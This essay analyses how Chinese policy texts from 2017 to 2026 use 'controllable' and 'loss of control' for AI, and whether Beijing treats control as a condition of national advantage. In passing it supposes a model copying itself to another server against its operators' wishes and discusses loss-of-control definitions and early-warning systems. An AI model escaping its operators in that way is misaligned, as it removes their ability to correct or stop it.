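# Controllability as a Condition for AI Power in Chinese Official Thinking

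## What "controllable" means and how to read Chinese policy texts

Controllability (可控, *kekong*) is a standing requirement in Chinese policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The word appears in speeches by Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, in laws and technical standards, in articles by officers in People's Liberation Army (PLA) journals, and in the work of scholars who advise the government, usually in the phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Since 2024 officials have also written about "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI.

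Foreign analysts disagree about what the word "controllable" commits Beijing to. It may express a belief that a country must control its AI systems to develop them quickly or beat its rivals with them. It may also refer to the party's control over what AI systems output, or to chips and software that no foreign government can cut off. Sometimes it is probably just a phrase that officials repeat because their superiors use it. To choose between these readings, a reader has to identify what kind of control a sentence refers to and what, if anything, its author says depends on that control.

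### The terms

| Chinese | Literal sense | Usual translations |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 (*kekong*) | can control | controllable |
| 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) | safe/secure, can control | safe and controllable; secure and controllable |
| 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | by one's own decision, can control | indigenous and controllable; independent and controllable |
| 失控 (*shikong*) | lose control | loss of control; out of control |

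The term 可控 ("controllable") does not specify who controls what. 安全 is also ambiguous, because it is the ordinary Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), objects to this on behalf of Chinese engineers. Zhao wants to preserve the distinction between safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security, which concerns harm that hostile surroundings do to the system. If a car's perception software misjudges a scene although no part has failed, or an attacker breaks into it remotely, a Chinese risk review would file either problem under 安全风险. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the customary Chinese translation is the same for both names.

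Foreign readers can misread Chinese policy texts without noticing. In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a 人工智能安全承诺 and released it in English as a pledge on AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the pledge as an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western concerns.

自主可控 has been translated less well. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translates it as "indigenous, controllable" in its English version of the *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), while Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* uses "self-controlled". Another version, "autonomously controllable", is especially misleading because it makes an English reader think of autonomous machines. Lingua Sinica explains the Chinese phrase as a call for independence from foreign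 suppliers and platforms.

### Four meanings of one English word

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A fourth meaning is human control of the machine itself.

An AI researcher in London or San Francisco takes "controllable" to mean under human control. The Chinese term for the loss of that control is 失控, which, as far as Arcesati knows, Xi first used specifically about AI in July 2026. Chinese authors have only recently tried to define it. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. It defines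 an AI system as out of control if the system does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene in it. Either condition can occur without the other. A system may pursue the wrong goal while its operators can still switch it off, or it may do exactly what they want even though nobody could stop it.

The "or" makes this a wide definition, and a chatbot that ignores its instructions already meets it. Under the same heading, the glossary also lists terrorists learning from AI how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case knowledge has escaped control, though the AI may be working as instructed. The core meaning of the term, which is also how most people outside China use it, is narrower and covers cases where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. English-language authors are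 not much more careful, though. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that even people who discuss the risk at length rarely establish what control is, and argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. It is useful to ask who holds control when reading Chinese texts, since it may be an engineer, a censor, a network administrator or the nation.

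Political control stems from a different fear, that of threats to political security. Article 3 of the National Security Law makes political security the foundation of all national security work, and the State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) has a section headed with the instruction to put political security first. Decoding China, a reference work on Chinese political vocabulary, identifies the party-state as the key beneficiary of "security" in Chinese usage. For AI, this means controlling what a model may write. The Tsinghua glossary quotes a passage on "safety guardrails" from the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a Chinese government-backed document on AI risk, which calls for filters on a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". Such filters can block a recipe for nerve gas or a remark about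 the party's history, and the passage does not distinguish between the two uses.

In cybersecurity, the worry is that an outsider will take control of a system. In 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, drafted rules for reviewing network products. One of the risks to be reviewed was that someone might illegally control, interfere with or interrupt a product in operation.

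Independence from foreign suppliers stems from that worry but goes well beyond it. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes leaders of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology stressing that foreign network technology tends not to be "controllable". The conclusion was that China must build its own "independent and controllable" networks.

Drafters mix these senses freely. Article 24 of the National Security Law commits the state to developing "indigenous, controllable" strategic technologies. Article 25 covers the "security and controllability" of core network technology, infrastructure and data, as well as the policing of harmful information online. Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), uses 自主可控 in its passage on chips and software and "controllability" alone in its passage on risk.

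The meanings of "controllable" can give different answers for the same model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model on Chinese chips, hackers cannot break into it, and it never produces text that a censor would remove. It could still copy itself to another server against its operators' wishes. Three of the four kinds of control would be in place, but the model would be 失控 ("out of control") in the sense that matters most to AI safety researchers. Conversely, a well-behaved model could run on imported chips whose sale the US government could block at any time.

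### The phrase before AI

The term 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") is older than Chinese AI policy. *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (The China Project, 2017) says it had been in use for at least five years by 2013, when Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, leaked documents on US surveillance. Chinese commentators had already named eight American companies, including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft, the "Eight Guardian Warriors" and compared them with the Eight-Nation Alliance, whose armies once invaded Beijing. They wanted to know what those companies' machines were doing inside Chinese networks.

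Bank regulators turned the phrase "secure and controllable" into a rule in September 2014. Technology that met this description was to make up 15 percent of the banking sector's technology in 2015 and at least 75 percent in 2019, according to Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China*. Certain products had to rest on Chinese-owned intellectual property, use government-certified encryption and come from a "controllable" supply chain. Suppliers also had to deposit their source code with the regulator. American trade officials objected. They thought a controllable supply chain might simply mean more local vendors, according to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015). The United States questioned the rules at the World Trade Organization in March 2015. The US commerce secretary met Premier Li Keqiang the following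 month, and Beijing soon announced that it would suspend the rules.

The phrase "secure and controllable" stayed in use, and the insurance regulator put it into draft rules that October. In December 2016 a CAC official, Zhao Zeliang, called for a "secure and controllable" internet while presenting China's first cybersecurity strategy, Insurance Journal (2016) reported. The CAC issued its draft review rules two months later, and the law firm Hunton expected "secure and controllable" to become the common standard for security assessments under the new Cybersecurity Law. *信息安全技术 信息技术产品安全可控评价指标 第5部分* (2018), part of a national standard, sets out indicators for rating how secure and controllable (安全可控) a general-purpose computer is, and a companion part covers office software.

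Foreign companies suspected that a supplier's nationality would decide its rating. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warned that under vague criteria, regulators could rate Chinese suppliers as more secure simply because local firms looked more "controllable". The China Project thought the rules as a whole were meant to keep outside powers from controlling China's networks and to secure the government's power to regulate and monitor what people do on them. So when officials began to apply 安全可控 to AI, they were reusing a procurement term that already had three of the four meanings. The new meaning was human control of a machine with its own goals.

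In banking, the phrase came with a numerical target and a deadline, so it was not empty there. Beijing still gave way within a year, when the trade cost rose.

### Which texts carry the most authority

How much a reader can learn from a sentence about control depends on who wrote it and who has to act on it. The texts below are listed roughly from most to least authoritative.

1. Speeches by top leaders. Xi's own words set the line for everyone below. Full texts on AI are scarce, and Arcesati notes that before the July 2026 speech Xi's richest remarks on the subject had reached outsiders only in summary.
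2. Politburo readouts. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, holds a study session roughly every six weeks, at which an expert lectures and Xi speaks. State media then publish a summary, the readout. It stays close to what Xi said, but editors have chosen what to keep. Its authority shows in what happens next: after the AI session of April 2025, as Lingua Sinica describes, provincial leaders hurried to declare their agreement in public, a ritual called *biaotai* (表态).
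3. State Council plans. The State Council is China's cabinet, and its plans hand out work to ministries and local governments. National laws formally outrank them, but Chinese legislators often write vague principles and leave regulators to make them concrete.
4. Regulators' frameworks and technical standards. These come from the CAC and from standards committees. Some standards bind and many more are only "recommended", though CSIS found that a recommended standard can become compulsory in practice once a government buyer puts it on a procurement list.
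5. Military journals. PLA officers and researchers use them to argue with one another. An article shows what its author thinks and what the editors were willing to print, which is some way short of doctrine.
6. Scholars' essays. Some of the authors advise the government. Nobody has to follow them.

More authoritative texts tend to give less detail. Xi can move the whole system with one adjective, but a bank manager in 2014 learned more from the 75 percent target. Where a topic appears in a text also matters. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, observed in the DigiChina forum that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI, or to get a perfunctory mention in a list of governance topics. Such a mention is weak evidence of a priority, even when the speaker is Xi.

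### Three grades of condition

Once it is clear which kind of control an author means, the next question is how much the author makes depend on it. This dependence comes in three grades, illustrated here with invented sentences.

- Control is a stated goal. It appears beside other aims, and nothing depends on it: "We will make our AI innovative, open, safe and controllable."
- Control is a condition of use or speed. Without it, AI may not go into service or cannot develop fast: "Only when we have AI under control can we deploy it widely and develop it quickly."
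- Control is a condition of advantage. Without it, a country cannot gain or keep a lead over its rivals through AI: "Only a country that keeps its AI under control can stay ahead of the others."

The Chinese wording gives some help in telling goals from conditions. 确保 ("ensure") normally introduces a goal, while 前提 ("precondition") and the construction 只有……才 ("only if … then") introduce conditions. Many sentences are harder to place, such as when an official ties control to the "healthy and orderly development" of AI. That phrase could mean fast development or merely orderly development, and the sentence mentions nothing that competes with control, so it reaches the middle grade at most.

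A government can treat control as a condition of use, the middle grade, without treating it as a condition of advantage, the top grade. It may hold back every system it cannot control and still believe that this caution puts it behind a less careful competitor. A statement belongs in the top grade only if it connects control to a country's position relative to others, which requires some reference to those other countries.

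The test can also mislead because of what "controllable" means. "China cannot lead in AI without 自主可控 chips" states a condition of advantage, but the condition is a domestic supply of hardware. The sentence is not evidence that the speaker thinks China would lose the lead if an AI system escaped control.

### Coordinating development and security

Even an explicit "only if" sentence may mean less than its grammar suggests, because the party writes such sentences for every sector from a standing formula, 统筹发展和安全 (coordinate development and security). The formula appears in Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) translates it as doing "overall planning for development and security", while LexisNexis' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2025)* (2025) uses "balance development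 and security". "Balance" suggests a trade-off, but 统筹 is closer to one planner arranging both together.

Article 8 of the 2015 National Security Law already called for coordinating national security with economic and social development. Jie, in *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and Development in Theoretical Perspective"), singles out 29 October 2020, when the party's Central Committee gave more prominence to the formula "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) by writing it into the guiding thought for the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan. Chen and Guo (2023), in *统筹发展和安全的政治经济学解析*, an economic analysis of the formula, interpret "security" as covering every field of security.

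A related saying makes security the precondition of development. Arguing for a national security commission in November 2013, Xi said that "national security and social stability are the precondition of reform and development." The next sentence of the speech uses the full 只有……才 form to say that reform and development can keep advancing only with security and stability. Lanzhou University's *学习参考* (2025), a reader for the university's party study groups, places the passage first among Xi's remarks on security. At the party congress of October 2022, Xi went further and called social stability the precondition of national strength, a line that Tsinghua University (2023) included in its quotations for National Security Education Day. A Politburo meeting in August 2025, quoted in People's Daily (2025), set a corresponding "bottom line": development must not come at the expense of security.

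Both sentences score well on the three-grade test, though neither is about AI. The 2013 sentence nearly states a condition of speed, and the 2022 sentence nearly states a condition of advantage, except that it doesn't mention rivals. An official who needs a line on AI can put "AI" in front of both nouns in the template and produce what looks to a foreign reader like a considered view about control and power. The official could do the same for grain or banking, each of which has its own article in the National Security Law.

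The formula can also support faster development. Jie describes one possible relation between security and development in which each is the precondition of the other. On that view, an official can argue just as correctly that China should hurry because it will be insecure if it falls behind in AI.

A conditional sentence about AI is better evidence of a real belief when the text adds something beyond the template, such as an account of how an AI system would escape its operators and what the country would then lose, or a rule that keeps uncontrolled systems out of service. Without such an addition, the sentence is weaker evidence but should not be dismissed, since Party officials may well believe their own formula, and bank regulators turned a stock phrase into a purchasing quota in 2014.

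## Party and state plans for winning an advantage in AI, 2017 to 2025

The State Council's development plan of July 2017 and the readouts of two Politburo study sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025, all deal with both national advantage in AI and control over AI. None of them contains the claim that China must control AI to win with it, though the leadership would probably have included it in one of these texts if it believed it. The drafters addressed winning and control in separate sentences and made winning depend on other things, mainly speed and scientific breakthroughs. They came closest to linking the two in 2017, when the State Council wanted safety rules for driverless cars so that the cars could spread quickly.

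### The 2017 plan

The opening lines of the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan include "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI" among its purposes, in DigiChina's full English translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition, in which China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It calls for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

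The word 可控 ("controllable") occurs three times in the Chinese text of the plan. It first appears in the opening survey of China's strategic situation, at the end of a paragraph on risks. The paragraph says that while vigorously developing AI, China must take the risks seriously and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". The phrase 在……的同时 ("at the same time as") joins the two duties without making either depend on the other. The risks listed are lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and strain on law, social ethics and international norms, but not AI escaping its operators' control.

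Advantage and control appear in the same sentence only once, in the section on overall deployment. There the State Council wants to ensure (确保) that China is ahead in theory, holds the commanding heights in technology, and keeps applications "secure and controllable". The three clauses are grammatically parallel and would mean the same in any order. Control applies to applications, and the lead over other countries comes from theory and technology. This is a stated goal, the lowest of the three grades.

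The third use, near the end of the plan, is a little stronger. In a passage on supervision, the State Council wants to keep AI development within a safe and controllable range (安全可控范围). This comes close to a condition of use, because a range implies that some things lie outside it. But the same sentence gives effects on employment as the near-term concern and effects on social ethics as the long-term one, and the plan has no rule for keeping an uncontrollable system out of use.

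The sentence that comes closest to making control a condition of speed does not use the word "controllable". In it, the State Council tells regulators to hurry with safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, "to lay a legal foundation for the rapid application of new technology". On this account, the rules come first and make fast deployment possible. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang explains how this worked for cars. Existing law did not provide for driverless cars, so they could not leave the laboratory until officials had set up test zones and written rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By March 2026, robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities, while American authorities had allowed commercial service in six.

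So in this one field, safety regulation came before speed. This is only partial evidence about control, because even a perfectly controllable driverless car would have needed legal permission to use the road.

The State Council's plan lists "robot alienation" (机器人异化) among the problems for international study. The drafters did not explain the phrase, which could mean machines turning against their makers.

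### The October 2018 session

On 31 October 2018, Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured the Politburo on AI, and Xi Jinping then spoke. According to the readout in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called faster AI development an "important strategic handhold" for gaining "the initiative in global science and technology competition". He also said that core technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands", which is control in the sense of independence from foreign suppliers.

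The sentence about controlling AI itself comes three paragraphs after the one about competition, in the last paragraph, which covers people's livelihoods, schools, hospitals, elder care, smart cities and policing. Xi then asks officials to analyse and prevent risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". The paragraph does not mention other countries. Controllability is again a stated goal, and the surrounding topics suggest that Xi had in mind AI that the state uses on or for its own population.

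*Develop and control*, the South China Morning Post's report on the session, reported Xi as saying that China must "develop, control and use" AI to secure its future. "Control" here probably means owning the technology, since the newspaper's summary mentions a firm grasp of core technologies. But readers could easily have taken it to mean that AI must be controllable to give China an advantage.

### The April 2025 session

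The Politburo did not hold another study session on AI until 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that one earlier lecturer spent over three months preparing and that there can be three dress rehearsals. Officials plan these sessions carefully, so it is reasonable to look closely at the grammar of the readout.

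This time Xi did state a condition for gaining an advantage in AI, but it was scientific progress rather than controllability. In CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese beside an English version, he says China must (必须) achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI (占领先机、赢得优势). The word 必须 makes the advantage depend on the breakthroughs explicitly enough for the top grade.

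In the next sentence Xi calls for work on high-end chips and basic software, and for a system of AI hardware and software that is 自主可控. CSET's translation of Xinhua's readout has "win superiority" where Xi speaks of gaining an advantage, and "autonomously controllable" for 自主可控. Xi is asking for independence from foreign suppliers, but a reader of the English alone could reasonably conclude that he has made control over AI a condition of superiority over other countries. In *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's collection of comments on the session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis reads Xi's sentence as a direct response to the threat of falling behind under American technology controls. The 2017 plan does not contain the phrase 自主可控, and in 2018 Xi expressed the idea in other words.

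Control over AI itself comes up three paragraphs later. Xi says that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", asks for faster work on laws and ethical standards, and calls for "a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system". These measures are meant to ensure (确保) that AI is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控), the same three adjectives as in 2017 and 2018. The sentence does not mention a lead or a rival. The drafters had just used a conditional construction for research but did not use one for control. This seems to be the best textual evidence that, as of April 2025, the leadership did not treat control over AI systems as a condition of advantage.

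One passage near the start of Xi's speech points the other way. It lists tasks: advance innovation, industry and applications, improve the mechanisms for regulating AI, and firmly grasp the initiative (主动权) in AI development and governance. In 2018 he had used the word 主动权 for what China stood to gain in global competition. In a Chinese sentence of this kind, the last clause can be either another task or the result of the earlier ones. If it is the result, regulation helps China gain the initiative, as research and industrial policy do, but the passage still doesn't make regulation a condition for gaining it. "Initiative in governance" may also mean only a leading part in writing international rules, which ChinaTalk considers one dimension of the competition over AI.

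### Monitoring, early warning and emergency response

By 2025 AI was being treated as a hazard, and the measures that Xi attached to "controllable" resemble the way a government prepares for floods. Officials monitor the hazard, raise an alarm when it reaches some level, and have a plan for what happens next. The 2017 plan already had a very similar sequence for natural disasters, with AI used for the monitoring.

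For AI, monitoring would mean tracking what systems can do and what happens when people use them. A warning requires a threshold, and an emergency response requires someone with the authority to act, for example by taking a system out of service. The readout gives no thresholds and doesn't say who would act. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has been more specific. Its documents at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 included a plan for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". ChinaTalk sees an echo of this language in Xi's remarks.

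Specialists disagree about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the DigiChina forum, called the remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgment yet of AI safety concerns. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, point out that the leadership had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and that safety usually gets a sentence or two in such documents, not a paragraph. They also found similar mechanisms in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the revised national emergency plan of February 2025. The idea dates back to at least 2017, when the State Council asked for an early warning mechanism for AI security and for ways of handling emergencies in complex AI scenarios.

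Helen Toner of CSET was struck mainly by how little the message had changed despite major changes in the technology. Neither large language models nor generative AI appears in the readout. Wagner and Zhou think it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the risks of the most advanced systems. Existing regulation dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, so "controllable" may still have referred mainly to those.

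An alarm system is also a fairly permissive kind of control. Developers can deploy an AI system, and the authorities react if something goes wrong. A condition of use would require developers to show first that the system was under control. Xi's paragraph therefore still states controllability as a goal rather than a condition of use, although it has more mechanisms behind it than the 2018 sentence did.

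### From the "AI+" targets to the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued opinions on its "AI+" initiative, which CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* summarises as accelerated adoption of AI across virtually every industry. In the Chinese text, 安全可控 is the last of five guiding phrases, after forward planning, systematic layout, sector-specific policies and open sharing. The numerical targets are all for adoption, with new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. These opening passages set no target for 安全可控, whereas the bank rules of 2014 did.

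The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, gives AI much more room than the 2021 plan did. In DigiChina's forum on the new plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six. The first chapter uses familiar wording about advantage and applies it to the whole economy. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter calls on the country to build on its advantages, remove bottlenecks and strengthen weak links so that it can "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". The second chapter repeats the formula about coordinating development and security.

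In writing about this plan, "controllable" usually means Chinese-made when it appears near "advantage", so the condition of advantage it describes is a domestic supply of technology. Chorzempa cites the plan's aim of "self-reliant, controllable" inputs for AI that do not depend on the United States. A few months earlier, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) had argued that domestic AI is essential for new competitive advantages and that China cannot rely on "building its own house in someone else's yard". It wanted breakthroughs in core technologies to give the country a "controllable" foundation.

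On risk, The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) highlighted the word "orderly" in the draft, along with calls for refined regulations and safe use of AI in government. The State Council had already used the phrase "healthy and orderly development" in 2017, in a passage on pilot projects, and it was in the headline of the April 2025 readout. The plan also adds what it calls "trigger-based regulation", which is more informative. Zhang explains that regulators let an innovation go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete risk emerges. This follows the same logic as Xi's alarm system, and it does not make prior control a condition of use.

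### What China is trying to win

How much control matters depends on what an advantage in AI consists of. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argues in DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session that Beijing thinks it can win the competition with the United States by adopting AI widely. On that view, Beijing has little interest in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work. Johnson (2025) disagrees in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, describing frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of Beijing's strategy that support each other.

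If the goal is adoption, an AI system that escapes control is mainly a dangerous product. It could do serious damage at home and lose the country trust and money, but thousands of other systems would keep working. If the goal is AGI, the advantage consists largely in being able to direct one very capable system, so an AGI that nobody can direct gives its builders no lead. On Johnson's reading, then, control would logically be close to a condition of advantage, even if no official had written it down.

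The early texts contain little evidence that AGI was a goal. Johnson cites a phrase in the 2017 plan that he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The phrase appears in a box of research topics, and DigiChina's translators rendered 通用, the word Johnson translates as "general", as "common". In the plan's basic principles, the State Council refers to commercialising AI when it explains how China will create a competitive advantage. Johnson has stronger evidence from local policy. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and issued measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI".

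Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, and according to Triolo, the plan's verb for it is "explore". In the texts up to 2025, "advantage" is therefore better read as strength in research and industry, with wide use of the results. Johnson sees AGI behind all of these texts, but even he reads "safe, reliable, and controllable" as shaped by the party's priorities for internal security and political-military integration, rather than as being about keeping control of a powerful machine.

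In the forum on the 2025 session, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute expects Beijing to support AGI as long as it has economic uses and "basic safety mechanisms". That would be a condition of use, but it is her inference, not Chinese policy wording. She rejects some outsiders' assumption that the party would never allow AGI because it could not tolerate an intelligence beyond its control.

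### Whether control follows strength

Official wording is only part of the evidence, since a government can repeat a phrase for years while its conduct changes. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that Beijing puts growth first when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. If they are right, the government chooses control once it is confident of its strength, so control would not be a precondition for that strength.

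Singer and Sheehan divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, China was catching up and regulation was light. From 2020 to late 2022, officials believed China had largely caught up, and the economy could absorb some damage. The state cracked down on technology companies and wrote its first rules for algorithms. The third period began in November 2022, when ChatGPT's release showed that China had fallen behind. Economic growth was very weak, and regulators relaxed their controls. The fourth began with DeepSeek's success in early 2025, and in this period China's technology looks strong but its economy does not.

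The 2017 and 2018 texts both fall in the first period, and events in that period fit the account well. Chinese startups' share of global equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, while the CAC played only a marginal part in AI policy. The wording of the texts fits less well, because the State Council called for "controllable" AI three times in a plan where it also openly admitted that China lagged behind developed countries.

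April 2025 is harder to use as a test. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that confidence and economic growth had come apart for the first time since 2017, so their account makes no clear prediction. The readout is mixed too. Xi spoke about risk at greater length than in 2018, as one would expect from a more confident leader, but he also conceded "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. (That sentence is in the CSIS version and missing from CSET's translation.)

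None of the three dates falls between 2020 and 2022, when control was supposedly at its height, so the texts cannot confirm that half of the argument. Xi used the same three adjectives in 2018, before the crackdown, and in 2025, after the loosening. The phrase by itself is therefore a poor guide to how strict Beijing is being.

A better test came in April 2023, when the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of training data and outputs. This was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars proposed changes, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was considerably softer. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan used a party saying as the title of an analysis of the shift, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." If the government had regarded this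 sort of control as necessary for catching up, it would have kept the strict draft.

In 2023, however, Beijing relaxed control over what models write, without giving up anyone's ability to correct a model or switch it off. The episode counts heavily against the idea that Chinese leaders see political control as a condition of advantage, but it provides almost no evidence of how they see human control of the models themselves. Singer and Sheehan found signs of tightening in 2025, such as labels on AI-generated content and reports that some DeepSeek employees had surrendered their passports. Those measures control information and people, so the same limit applies to them.

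Another, simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that regulators respond to products already in use. In 2017 there was not much AI in daily use. By the early 2020s, as the Carnegie Endowment paper notes, hundreds of millions of Chinese people were getting their news and shopping suggestions from algorithms. Regulators would have had reason to act whether or not they felt confident. But this does not explain why they softened the rules in 2023, just as chatbots were spreading. The need to catch up explains that better.

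Readers of the 2026 plan disagreed about its tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed "an air of confidence", while Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) describes the tone on AI as "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had built seven of the 28 highest-rated language models. Both could be right if confidence makes Beijing more cautious, as the Carnegie account would predict. But a subdued tone does not restrict any AI system, and trigger-based regulation still lets developers act before regulators do.

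## Ding Xuexiang's brakes comparison and other statements to foreign audiences

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that a driver who is unsure of the brakes cannot confidently press the accelerator. He went further than the State Council's plans and the Politburo readouts by treating control as a condition of speed, but he did not treat it as a condition of national advantage. Neither did China's UN ambassador, Foreign Ministry and premier in their statements to foreign audiences over the preceding two years. They presented control over AI as being for the good of humanity, and mostly treated the pursuit of national advantage as something to prevent.

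### The published versions

Ding, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body, had finished his address and was answering a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. The closest thing to an official English text is the summary published by the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published a second version, which it labels a transcript. Cao's *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives a third. Xinhua, the state news agency, also covered the answer in *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025).

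| Version | The brakes | The accelerator | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | driver "not sure the brake is functional" | "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" | "disorderly competition" |
| Geopolitechs | "braking system is not well controlled" | "cannot confidently step on the accelerator" | "uncontrolled competition among nations" |
| Cao | "don't have control over the brakes system" | "can't confidently press the accelerator" | competition "without order or regulation" |
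| Xinhua | omitted | omitted | "disorderly competition among nations" |

The word "control" appears in two of the versions but not in the official one, so an English reader can't safely draw conclusions from the word itself. In the official version, the driver has to know that the brakes work, which suggests testing them before speeding up. In the other two, the driver only has to have control of them. But in all three, confident acceleration depends on the brakes.

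In a report that was also for foreign readers, Xinhua quoted Ding's sentence about "the right balance between development and security" but left out the car comparison that followed it. Its editors may have seen the comparison as only an illustration of the party's standing formula.

### Speed, but not a lead

Ding presents control as a condition of speed, since a driver with good brakes dares to go faster. His comparison adds to the formula about coordinating development and security a reason why control would help.

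But Ding did not say what could go wrong with AI or what the brakes consist of. He came closest when he said that China has "robust regulatory systems, institutions and measures". That description is broad enough to include rules on what chatbots may write, so the brakes could mean political control as easily as an engineer's ability to switch off a model.

Ding's condition also concerns the driver's willingness to accelerate, not the car's ability to. A car with bad brakes accelerates as well as any other, and a reckless driver could stay in front until the first sharp bend. A driver who fears being overtaken more than crashing would accelerate anyway, and a Pentagon memo of January 2026 weighs the risks of AI in roughly that way.

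Ding's sentence links control to speed. It implies that China needs control to lead in AI only if we add the premise that China needs speed to lead. The State Council's 2017 plan comes close to that premise with its aim of a first-mover advantage, but Ding didn't state it, and the rest of his answer makes the inference hard to attribute to him. His expressway comparison doesn't mention other cars. He said the purposes of Chinese AI were economic transition, modernisation and a better life for 1.4 billion people, and that China would not "engage in excessive international competition".

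Ding then warned other countries that if they descend into disorderly competition, AI will become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He treated the race as a threat to control. If he thought countries win the race by keeping their AI under control, he would have had less to worry about, because each would have a selfish reason to do so. His remedy was a set of rules made through the United Nations, which he credited with managing nuclear safety and biosecurity.

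The wording of Ding's warning about competition varies more than that of the brakes comparison. In the official English, he rejected "excessive" or "disorderly" competition, which does not rule out ordinary competition. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns for international limits on AI, quotes a recording in which the English is "reckless competition". "Reckless" implies that the competitors are at fault, while "disorderly" implies only a lack of rules.

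Ding spoke the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025) read his speech as implying that, on AI policy, China is not the US. If that reading is right, the brakes comparison was partly a way to present China as careful.

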